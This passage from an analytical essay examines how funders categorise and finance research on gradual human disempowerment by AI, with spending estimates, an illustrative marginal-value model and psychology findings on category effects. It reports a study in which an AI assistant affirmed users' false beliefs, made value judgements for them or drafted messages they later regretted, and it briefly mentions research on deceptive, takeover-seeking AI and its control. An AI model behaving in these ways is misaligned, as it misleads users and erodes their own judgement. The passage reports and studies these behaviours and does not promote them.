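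Gradual disempowerment therefore belongs under structural risks. Shah and his co-authors also put most failures of "multi-multi alignment" there, where many AI systems serve many different people and the combined result is bad. That is close to Duvenaud's worry about honest advisers who can't get their clients to cooperate. But the paper covers neither structural risks nor mistakes. Shah and his co-authors expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with mistakes. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

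This choice is sensible for a company, but it would be strange for a charitable funder to copy it. If developers can't build the institutions, somebody else has to pay for them. A funder that used only misuse and misalignment as headings, because the company works on those areas, would drop the subject without having judged it unimportant.

Shah and colleagues add that some technical work also helps with structural risks. For example, if developers learn to train AI towards any target they choose, regulators can require it to meet standards that are hard to write down exactly. A tagger could count alignment research in the middle total for this reason. But the same reasoning applies to most alignment research, and including it all would make the total useless for deciding whether gradual disempowerment gets enough funding.

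The risk list with the most official backing is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The section on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy in 12 pages, compared with 26 for malicious use.

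The two political economists' study doesn't fit clearly into either part, because it concerns tax revenue and voting more than jobs. On autonomy, BABL AI's *International AI Safety Report Warns of Emerging Frontier Risks as Capabilities Accelerate* mentions evidence that heavy reliance on AI tools may weaken critical thinking. That is a harm to individual minds, and a population could lose its influence over the state even if everyone in it were thinking clearly.

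The report classes "loss of control" as a malfunction, so the category is not the better fit for gradual disempowerment that its name suggests. According to the security association ASIS, the report uses the term to mean that at least one AI system is operating beyond anyone's control, which misaligned goals make more likely. Every system in the AI-funded state is under somebody's control, so a proposal about that state would go to reviewers who expected something else.

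None of the report's headings names gradual disempowerment, although its writing group knew of the idea. The group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The heading is probably missing because the report sorts risks by how they first appear, and the early signs of gradual disempowerment appear in labour markets and in people's reliance on AI.

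80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration among its "core problems". It lists gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", along with subjects such as space governance, the moral status of digital minds and catastrophic AI misuse. Misuse is also one of the two areas that Google DeepMind concentrates on in its plan, so a place among the emerging priorities doesn't prove that a problem lacks money.

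80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment separately, but its profile of the problem, which it labels "exploratory", describes it as difficult to disentangle from power-seeking AI and from questions about digital minds. 80,000 Hours still recommends more research, and suggests that people trained in history, economics, sociology and political science could do it. It uses the list to direct people to problems, so the entry gives an economist an obvious place to look for a career but not for a grant.

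80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* calls "gradual disempowerment" a bit of a misnomer, since the change could happen quickly. An auditor who searched grant descriptions for the word "gradual" would miss applicants who avoid it for the same reason.

### Where a proposal could go

Coefficient Giving, which spends the most on AI safety of the funders discussed here, organises its grants mostly by kind of work. Its AI governance call listed technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) uses the headings visibility, safeguards and capacity, which in practice mean measuring AI, building protections against it and training people.

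Gradual disempowerment is no worse off than misuse under either scheme, because neither risk has its own heading. The political economists could have applied to the governance call under policy development or threat modelling while it was open. They would have had to show that their work was relevant to a catastrophe, and the funder's example might have discouraged them because it mentioned humanity's permanent disempowerment "by misaligned AI". Their project might also have been too small. The funder usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year, which may be more than two academics and an assistant need, and wanted smaller projects to try elsewhere first.

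The proposal would also have needed a grantmaker who wanted to spend time on it. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now requires active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. This favours unusual proposals, which no longer have to persuade a committee. But the funder describes staff time as the main limit on its work. A proposal on gradual disempowerment could go to several places at Coefficient Giving, none of them the obvious one, so a busy grantmaker may put it off.

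EA Funds, which pools money from individual donors, comes closer to having an obvious place for work on gradual disempowerment. Its Transformative AI Fund, launched in 2026 to succeed the Long-Term Future Fund, includes "post-AGI governance" in its main focus, meaning how people might run a society once AI can do most of what they do. The political economists' study fits that description well. But the subject is broader than gradual disempowerment, and a grant under it could equally concern coups.

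The fund, however, is tiny. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000, though it expects most grants to be smaller. It hopes to raise much more. Its predecessor made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. A grant of that size could pay for a pilot study, but not for a ten-year study of how often officials in government agencies overrule their AI.

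The OpenAI Foundation has far more money and a different purpose. Reuters reported on 27 May 2026 that the foundation, which controls OpenAI, would commit an initial $250 million to help workers and economies cope with disruption from AI. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba describe three areas of work: measuring what AI does to the economy, supporting people through the change, and building long-term economic security.

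Some of this is very close to the argument for gradual disempowerment. Siddarth and Zaremba observe that workers may lose bargaining power if their share of income falls. They want citizens to have a "real voice" in the institutions that shape economic change, and propose to test taxes on capital, public wealth funds and new ways of organising "post-AI political economies". The political economists could apply under long-term economic security with few changes to their proposal.

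Other work in the category would be harder to fund there. A study of which military jobs people should keep concerns the same loss of leverage, but it isn't economic policy. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab* places the economic work under "AI Resilience", together with biosecurity, model safety, cybersecurity, and children and youth. The military study doesn't obviously fit any of those either. The foundation would also be an awkward sponsor for research on whether AI companies' profits buy them too much political influence, because it controls one of those companies.

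The calls for proposals from Foresight Institute and Longview Philanthropy also come close, as do the Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom and fairness tracks.

Government grant programmes that name the problem are hard to find, though governments do get advice about it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, 2026), Moon and Boudreaux warn that no single change in gradual disempowerment looks catastrophic. They recommend that governments and other organisations track how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a decision. They also want organisations to assess whether they could return to human decision-making, which would require staff who still know how to do the work. A ministry that followed this advice would be working on gradual disempowerment, but it would probably record the cost under staff training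 or IT.

### How much money and how many people

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments last two or three years, so grantees' spending is probably growing more slowly than the commitments. The description of the total doesn't mention policy research, which is where most work on gradual disempowerment would fall. Dividing a narrow total for gradual disempowerment by $1 billion could therefore compare it with a budget that doesn't include it.

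Estimates for the whole field depend just as much on what people count. 80,000 Hours puts spending on AI alignment and control at about $1 billion. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to climate change in 2023, roughly twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies about $450 million to $750 million for AI. Neither figure shows how much went to gradual disempowerment.

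The table below is a small attempt to work that out from published amounts. Three of the commitments come from Coefficient Giving: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned; and $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Two more appear in an Observer survey of philanthropy by people in the AI industry. One is a $60 million experiment with unconditional cash by OpenResearch, a research lab that Sam Altman helped start. The other is $9 million from a competition run by the investor Reid Hoffman. It went to the newsroom CalMatters to expand Digital Democracy, an AI tool that analyses legislators' votes and campaign donations for journalists and voters.

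| Commitment | Amount ($ million) | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redwood Research | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | 0 | 0 to 68 | 68 |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic programme | 250 | 0 | 0 to 250 | 250 |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Digital Democracy | 9 | 0 | 0 to 9 | 9 |
| OpenResearch cash experiment | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
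| Total | 618 | 0 | 0 to 328 | 388 |

These seven commitments are not a representative sample, and they cover different years, so the totals don't measure annual spending. The total ranges from nothing on the narrow definition to $388 million on the broad one, which is more than Coefficient Giving committed to its AI safety portfolio in 2025. The middle total could be anywhere from zero to $328 million, and about three-quarters of the upper figure is the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. Siddarth and Zaremba don't divide that sum among their three areas, and they wrote in May that they expected to announce the first initiatives later in the year. An auditor would need to see individual grants to give a precise middle total.

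Two taggers would disagree about Digital Democracy. One could argue that it helps voters keep control of the state, which gradual disempowerment threatens. The other could reply that it gives voters information, and that an AI-funded government could ignore well-informed voters as easily as badly informed ones. Epoch AI is hard to tag for a different reason. Its economics programmes might belong in the middle total, but they are only part of what the $68 million pays for. Counting all or none of the grant will therefore be wrong, and the announcement gives no breakdown.

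Equal spending can also pay for very different things. In the cash experiment, about 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years and about 2,000 received $50 a month. Those payments come to roughly $40 million, so most of the budget went to participants, who spent much of it on essentials. The same sum could have paid for hundreds of years of work by political scientists.

Counting people avoids this problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, while only tens focus directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. It gives similarly low estimates for many other AI risks. Its profile of gradual disempowerment suggests four organisations where someone might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the original paper, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. The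 list is meant for job seekers and is not a full count of the field. Probably few people work full time on the problem under that name, but nobody has published a careful count.

A headcount of researchers needs the same tags as the funding. A labour economist who studies automation and wages belongs in the broad count. She belongs in the middle count if she also studies how falling wages affect workers' political influence, and in the narrow count only if she uses the term "gradual disempowerment". Many such economists are paid by their universities, so they wouldn't appear in a list of AI grants.

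### Unnamed, unfunded or out of sight

Work on gradual disempowerment can be funded under another name. The OpenAI Foundation describes its programme's three areas in terms of economic change, but much of the programme could turn out to be work on gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, gives the problem its own entry, but the entry comes with no grant money.

Another funder may support work that one funder leaves out. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, provide a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety, and it wants other funders to correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to increase its funding for technical safety research as AI improved, and it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some. Someone who audited only the largest funder in those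 years would have overestimated how neglected this research was, though not by much, because a small fund can't replace a large one.

A new category would be justified if good proposals fail or go unwritten because the subject has no category of its own. Being unnamed or unfunded is not enough. Low total funding could be a result of this problem, but it could also mean that funders read the proposals and found them all weak. 80,000 Hours, which would like more people to work on gradual disempowerment, wrote that there were as yet no convincing proposals for preventing it.

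To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs the applications the funder declined, its reasons for declining them and any record of officers passing proposals to one another. A funder can find all this in its own files, while outsiders can see only the grants it awarded. The funder can also ask researchers whether they considered applying and what stopped them.

Some grants are hard to trace. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, reported $126 million in grants for 2024. Observer found that about $82 million of this went to a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend grants later, and public filings don't show where the money goes from there. Hoffman's $1 billion Aphorism Foundation has no website, takes no applications and finds projects mostly through people he knows. It supports work on democracy and on AI, so some of its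 grants might well belong in the middle total, but a researcher outside Hoffman's network would have trouble finding out.

More transparent funders also keep some grants private. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause area, but will include private grants only in the aggregate figures. An outsider could follow its spending on gradual disempowerment only if the reports listed post-AGI governance separately from the rest of AI governance.

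Leaving out private grants can only make the public totals too low. General support for organisations that do many things can make the totals too high if the auditor counts all of it, or too low if the auditor counts none. The problem with general support is easier to fix, because the recipients know how their staff spend their time. A funder with ten large general grants could ask each recipient what share of its work concerns people's influence over the economy, the state or culture, and use the answers instead of the taggers' guesses.

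## Estimating what additional money could achieve

An audit shows how much a funder spends on gradual disempowerment, but not what more money would achieve. That depends on whether there is useful work to fund. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how to keep whole societal systems aligned with human interests. They think a serious response needs all four. Work of each kind has begun, but few projects have public cost figures.

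### What money could buy

Measurement is the easiest work to start. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, collects indicators of this kind. Anthropic runs a larger project, the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what consumers and businesses use its AI assistant, Claude, for (Anthropic 2026).

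Most such figures measure how much people use AI, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that heavy use can leave people with more power or with less. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost their say over the product, or they may get more done. The paper suggests adding interviews with people who work with the AI to the usage data. Interviews cost more than usage logs, but without them a funder could pay for years of data that don't show whether people are gaining or losing power.

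*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a more exact measure called empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards, or how much you would learn about the outcome by knowing what the person did. If voters are equally likely to choose either of two parties, their vote carries one bit of information about the budget when the parties want different budgets and the winner's always passes, but none when the same budget passes whoever wins. Empowerment also falls when people can still get what they want but only because somebody else provides it, as in a generous AI-funded state. The measure is hard to apply to a country because researchers can't list every action and outcome, as they can in a small simulated world.

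Limits on AI influence could include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning property, and taxes on AI revenue such as the token tax. A funder could pay people to draft and test such rules. Kulveit and his co-authors expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Complying with the limits costs money, and the more it costs, the harder companies will try to get round them. Competition between countries also weakens the limits. One of the co-authors has since written that red tape of this kind will probably fail in the long run but matters a great deal in the short run.

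The theory behind such limits is also at an early stage. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. The loss is the difference between what the person could have achieved alone and what they achieve with the adviser, measured by the goals they started with. An outside cap on the adviser's influence limits the part of the loss that comes from the person becoming less able to act on their goals. The paper leaves cases where the adviser changes the person's goals for later work.

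Projects to strengthen human influence could speed up democratic decisions, build AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, or improve forecasting. The clearest example with a known funding figure is Digital Democracy, an AI tool for following legislators' votes and donations, which received $9 million. Such a tool could work as planned and still not help much. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to cultural changes caused by AI.

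Research on whole systems is the hardest to price, because nobody knows what a finished product would look like. Kulveit and his co-authors have yet to see a compelling account of how a society could use very capable AI and still leave people with meaningful influence. One early project is a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", or stable ways of running such a society. Duvenaud organised it, according to Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Duvenaud has also pointed to the more concrete idea of training language models only on texts from before a certain year, such as 1950, and checking their forecasts against what happened next. If they forecast well, newer models might be able to predict a policy's effects.

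Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a rough idea of what researchers in this area cost. Forethought's 2026 budget was $4.1 million for about 13 staff, or $5.1 million for about 16 if it raised enough. Both work out to about $320,000 per person per year, including programmes and overheads. At that rate, $2 million pays for about six people for a year, though university researchers often cost less. This estimate is only a guide, because Forethought planned to work mainly on neighbouring subjects, such as AI-enabled coups and the character of AI systems, and its fundraising appeal doesn't mention gradual disempowerment by name.

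### A study of conversations with Claude

The largest measurement project so far, *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

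The researchers define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude might agree with a user that the government is plotting against him (reality distortion), decide for a user whether her partner is a bad person (value judgement distortion), or write messages that a user sends verbatim to someone he is dating (action distortion).

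A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were almost entirely irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so researchers could see common patterns without reading private chats.

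Over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of those given by human labellers. This is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale, a rater who answered "mild" every time would be more than one level out only on the severe conversations. The first filter also dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

Anthropic published the approximate rates in a summary of the study:

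| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but assistants have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% in the paper and 9.5% in Anthropic's chart. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

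They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then complained that the words weren't their own. The percentages are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

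To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 older conversations to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who chose to leave feedback may have changed.

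Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs up than average. Their ratings fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. Developers use human ratings to train assistants. In a separate test, the researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and chose among them using a standard preference model, which predicts the answers people will like. Choosing this way barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Ordinary training may therefore do little to correct the problem, though the test used an AI grader that sometimes classified similar answers differently.

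The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone becomes more dependent over months. The bigger problem for a funder interested in gradual disempowerment is that the study measures how individuals think and act, not how much influence people have over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the process Kulveit and his co-authors describe could happen with or without this kind of personal disempowerment. For example, voters in the AI-funded state could have accurate beliefs and sound values but no influence over the government.

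The definition also leaves out some losses that matter to society. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars doesn't count as disempowered if she has GPS and can still go where she wants. This is reasonable for one sailor, but if an army's officials have all forgotten how to run it without AI, they can't go back to doing so.

There may still be a connection. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If such teams win contracts and audiences with work that doesn't reflect their members' values, the economy and culture could drift from those values even while people still hold the jobs. The study doesn't test this, but a funder could pay for one that does.

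The original study needed access to Anthropic's data, which money alone couldn't have bought. But the researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so other AI companies could repeat the study on their own assistants. They also recommend interviews with users, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials. Outside researchers could do much of this with volunteers who agree to share their chats. At Forethought's average cost, three people working on this for a year would cost just under $1 million.

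### Whether the field is ready for more money

Funders can spend some money on measurement now, but measuring gradual disempowerment doesn't stop it. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". 80,000 Hours expects people in policy jobs to become important once researchers better understand the threat and its possible solutions.

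The difficulty remains even when the subject is narrower. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers only military AI and still finds that researchers need to do more exploratory work and agree on a formal definition. A funder can't easily pay for a solution when it is unclear what would count as the problem.

Duvenaud described gradual disempowerment on a forum as "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI systems that pretend to cooperate and later turn on people. He thought the latter was still underfunded. His view carries weight because he helped start the field and would presumably like to see it grow. If he is right, a large grant today might pay for essays that restate the problem, or for a widely quoted index that measures the wrong thing.

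The reply is that early money creates the projects. Researchers produce plans, so a field with very few researchers probably won't have one. Even without a plan, historians and economists could start on two questions that Kulveit and his co-authors raise: how to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing them, and where the tipping points are beyond which people can't regain their influence.

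There is some evidence that such people exist. One of the paper's authors published a long list of research projects and guessed that a bright undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and later reported that he had received seven. That is encouraging for a new subject, but applying took little effort and the offer still had places left. Forethought said in its fundraiser that it had a strong pool of applicants and might not be able to hire as many as it wanted. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and those applicants may have wanted to work on coups or space governance rather than gradual disempowerment.

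A few million dollars a year looks easy enough to spend well on researchers, workshops and better measurement. Spending tens of millions on large programmes would be much harder to justify, because nobody yet knows which programmes would keep people in control. How much a funder should spend between those amounts depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls.

### A model of the next dollar

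A simple model assumes that each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same share of the risk. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe at present, *B* the money that goes into preventing it each year, and *d* the fraction of the risk that a doubling removes. Increasing spending from *B* to *B* + *x* then lowers the probability by about

*p* × *d* × log₂((*B* + *x*) / *B*)

For a small increase, the reduction per dollar is

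*p* × *d* / (*B* × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. This is the marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. It falls as *B* grows because each doubling costs more than the last. A field that spends $2 million can double for another $2 million, while one that spends $55 million needs another $55 million. The ln 2 is there because the first dollar of a doubling does about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in it.

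Suppose a single funder pays for all work on misalignment and gradual disempowerment. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

| | Misalignment | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | 11% | 5% |
| Share of the risk that a doubling removes (*d*) | 5% | 2% |
| Annual spending (*B*) | $55 million | $2 million |
| Reduction in probability from the next $100,000 | about 1 in 69,000 | about 1 in 14,000 |

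On these estimates, the next dollar does five times as much good against gradual disempowerment as against misalignment, because so little money goes to gradual disempowerment now. This is true even though misalignment is more than twice as likely and doubling the spending on it removes more than twice as large a share of the risk. Without ln 2, which cancels in the comparison, the values per million dollars are 0.05 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.0005 for gradual disempowerment and 0.11 × 0.05 / 55 = 0.0001 for misalignment.

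The advantage of funding gradual disempowerment shrinks quickly as spending on it grows. If spending on misalignment stays at $55 million, the next dollar does equal good in either field once spending on gradual disempowerment has grown from $2 million to $10 million. That $8 million increase lowers the total risk by about 0.23 percentage points, compared with about 0.11 points if the funder spent it on misalignment. The whole increase therefore does about twice as much good as the alternative, although its first dollar does five times as much.

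A funder with a fixed budget would have to take the money from misalignment, which makes the remaining dollars there more valuable. In this model, the best split is proportional to *p* × *d*, regardless of current spending. Gradual disempowerment would therefore get 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0055), or about 15%, of the $57 million total, which is $8.8 million.

The estimate of *d* is the least reliable. Someone who has funded alignment research for years can at least ask what the last doubling of spending achieved. For gradual disempowerment, the funder has to guess, and the guess should take the doubts about readiness into account. Suppose it thinks a doubling would remove 2% of the risk if researchers can find an approach that works, and otherwise none. If it puts the chance of finding one at one in four, the average value of *d* is 0.5%. An extra dollar would then be equally useful on either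 problem once spending on gradual disempowerment reached $2.5 million, so the funder should add $500,000 instead of $8 million.

But that calculation assumes the funder can't learn which of the two possibilities is true. Suppose a one-off research programme costing $2 million could settle the question. If the answer is good, the funder adds the $8 million and gains about 0.12 percentage points compared with spending that money on misalignment. A one-in-four chance of this gain is worth about 0.031 points, while the $2 million would have achieved about 0.028 points if spent on misalignment. The programme is therefore a slightly better use of the money, even if it achieves nothing else. This is the argument that early money creates projects, and it depends on the research giving a clear answer.

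The probability matters as much as *d*. If gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than a misalignment catastrophe, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guessed, *p* is 1.1%. With *d* back at 2%, the two problems are equal at $2.2 million. A sceptic and an advocate who disagree only about *p*, which neither can measure, could therefore differ by almost $8 million a year.

The model is least reliable when spending is close to zero. The marginal value rises without limit as *B* shrinks, so the first dollar for any neglected problem appears almost infinitely valuable, even if nobody is available to do the work. A new field may need several researchers who can check one another's work before it produces much, in which case the second million dollars could do more good than the first. A funder should use the formula only for amounts that could pay for a real project.

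### Counting each catastrophe and each dollar once

The 11% and the 5% need to refer to different catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the permanent loss of human influence, which can overlap with extinction, from the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. An expert who puts the chance of losing influence at 5% may be including cases already counted in the 11%, in which misaligned AI seizes control or kills everyone.

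Suppose 3 of the 5 percentage points are of this kind. Tax reform and better democratic tools won't stop an AI that is already trying to take over, so the funder would be crediting them with preventing catastrophes they can't affect. With *p* corrected to 2%, the next dollar spent on gradual disempowerment does only twice as much good as one spent on misalignment, and the two are equal at $4 million instead of $10 million. Asking about rebellion, seizure and obedience is one way to assign each catastrophe to a single category. Some research may help with both problems. The funder can then add up its effects on each, without counting any catastrophe twice.

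Timing causes a similar mistake. People who die in an AI takeover in 2035 can't gradually lose their influence by 2060. If an expert's 5% estimate for gradual disempowerment applies only to worlds that escape misalignment, the overall chance is 0.89 × 5%, or about 4.5%. Work on misalignment also does slightly less good than it seems to, because humans would still gradually lose their influence in 5% of the worlds it saves. Both corrections are small here, but they would be large for someone who thought each catastrophe had a 50% chance.

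The formula also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. A funder who thinks a rich but powerless humanity is half as bad as extinction should halve the value of preventing disempowerment, which lowers the break-even point from $10 million to $5 million. The funder should state that judgement separately rather than express it as a lower probability.

*B* must include money from every funder, because returns diminish with the total amount of work. In the example, one funder pays for all the work in the field. Suppose instead that other foundations already spend $18 million a year on gradual disempowerment and nothing on misalignment. Total spending on gradual disempowerment is then $20 million, and the funder's next dollar does half as much good there as in misalignment. If the funder counted only its own $2 million in *B*, it would still estimate that the dollar did five times as much good.

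Leaving out other funders can also distort the result in the opposite direction. The break-even point for gradual disempowerment rises to about $180 million if we replace the $55 million figure for alignment and control with the 80,000 Hours estimate of about $1 billion and leave everything else unchanged. However, doubling $1 billion may remove a different share of the risk than doubling $55 million. The middle total for the seven published commitments is too uncertain to show whether the field's spending is above or below $180 million.

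## Predicting how a separate category would move money

Budget categories affect spending when decision-makers can't compare every project with every other, which is nearly always. If a funder estimated the value of the next dollar for each problem and spent accordingly, its categories would make no difference. How much money a category for gradual disempowerment would move, and who would lose it, depends on which comparisons decision-makers can't make.

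### When grouping makes no difference

Suppose a funder has $3 million and receives six proposals, each costing $1 million. The last column shows how much good each would do, in invented units.

| Proposal | Problem | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deceptive AI | Misalignment | 9 |
| Voters' control of an AI-funded state | Gradual disempowerment | 8 |
| Protecting hospital computers | Misuse | 7 |
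| Testing AI for hidden goals | Misalignment | 6 |
| Preventing AI-assisted coups | Power concentration | 5 |
| Essays on human influence | Gradual disempowerment | 3 |

A funder that knows these numbers picks the top three proposals and gets 24 units of good. It would pick the same three if it listed the voter study under misalignment, or put all six proposals under one heading, because it ranks them only by the good they do.

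The same is true when projects can use any amount of money. Let *V*₁(*x*₁) be the good done by spending *x*₁ on project 1, and so on for the others, with diminishing returns in each. The total is greatest when

*V*₁′(*x*₁) = *V*₂′(*x*₂) = … = λ

for every project that gets money, where *V*′ is the marginal value and λ is a single number for the whole budget. A project gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than λ. No category appears anywhere in this condition.

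A funder can also reach this result in two steps, by dividing the budget among categories and then dividing each category's money among its projects. But to divide the budget correctly among categories, it has to know how much good the last dollar in each one will do, and that depends on that category's projects. A funder that sets its category budgets in January can't know which proposals will arrive in June. It can correct a poor division later if it is willing to move money between categories.

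### How real funders depart from this

Programme officers don't have time to read every proposal carefully. If the voter study arrives in a pile of 40 alignment proposals and the officer can read only ten closely, she may well leave it out. The funder will then pay for the second misalignment project instead, and the total will fall from 24 units to 22. If the study were in a separate pile, the officer would at least read it carefully. This problem is probably common, since even Coefficient Giving is short of staff time.

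Reserving money by category can do harm whether the funder reserves nothing for gradual disempowerment or too much. If the funder reserves $1 million each for misalignment, misuse and power concentration, the voter study loses to the deception project, even though the study is better than the winners in the other two categories, and the total is 21. If the funder instead reserves $2 million for gradual disempowerment, it pays for the voter study, the essays and the deception project, and the total is 20, slightly worse than with no category for gradual disempowerment.

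An engineer who knows little political science might give every proposal in that subject a 5, which would be too low for the voter study and too high for the essays. A political scientist could tell the strong proposals from the weak ones, but if she reads only proposals on gradual disempowerment, nobody knows whether her 8 means the same as an engineer's 8. The funder also still has to decide how much money each reviewer can allocate.

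Even an evaluator with plenty of time and knowledge can misjudge a project if the criteria were written for another kind of work. If evaluators are asked how much a project would reduce the chance that an AI deceives its developers, they would have to answer "not at all" for the voter study.

A new category would attract new proposals, but it would also lead some researchers to rename what they already do. The coup researchers, for example, might describe their project as work on gradual disempowerment if they expected weaker competition in that category.

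Psychologists have measured another departure, which can occur even when nobody has reserved money or written bad criteria. People tend to divide things too evenly among whatever groups they see. This is an example of partition dependence, the tendency of judgements and allocations to change with how the same options are grouped. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, illustrate it with three students who have the same tastes and each buy 12 frozen dinners from a shop that sells chicken parmesan, beef ravioli and Szechwan beef. One student buys four of each. Another groups the dinners by cuisine and buys six Italian and six Chinese, so half her dinners are Szechwan beef. The third groups them by meat and buys six chicken and six beef, so half of hers are chicken parmesan.

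### How grouping changes judgements

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which studied diagrams that sort the reasons a car might fail to start into four to eight branches. People judged how likely each branch was. When the researchers removed some branches, those causes fell under a final branch for all other problems. That branch should have gained all the probability the missing branches had received, but it gained less, and the rest went to the causes still shown. Experts were affected as well as novices. People also judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches, although adding detail to the branches made little difference.

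A board that rates "misalignment, misuse, power concentration and other" would probably underrate gradual disempowerment in the same way. Reminding its members what "other" includes may not be enough to prevent this. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment in which people judged how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would next top *Business Week*'s ranking of business schools. The total probability rose when Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford each had their own line, but not when they were named within a single option. So a sentence about gradual disempowerment in the description of the misalignment category may do much less than a separate line in the budget.

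Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest this happens because people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. They tested the idea by asking members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study how to make such judgements well, to estimate the society's size in five years. Half were shown five ranges with only the last above 1,000 members, and they gave a median probability of 12% that membership would exceed 1,000. The other half were shown five ranges with four above 1,000, and their median was 27%.

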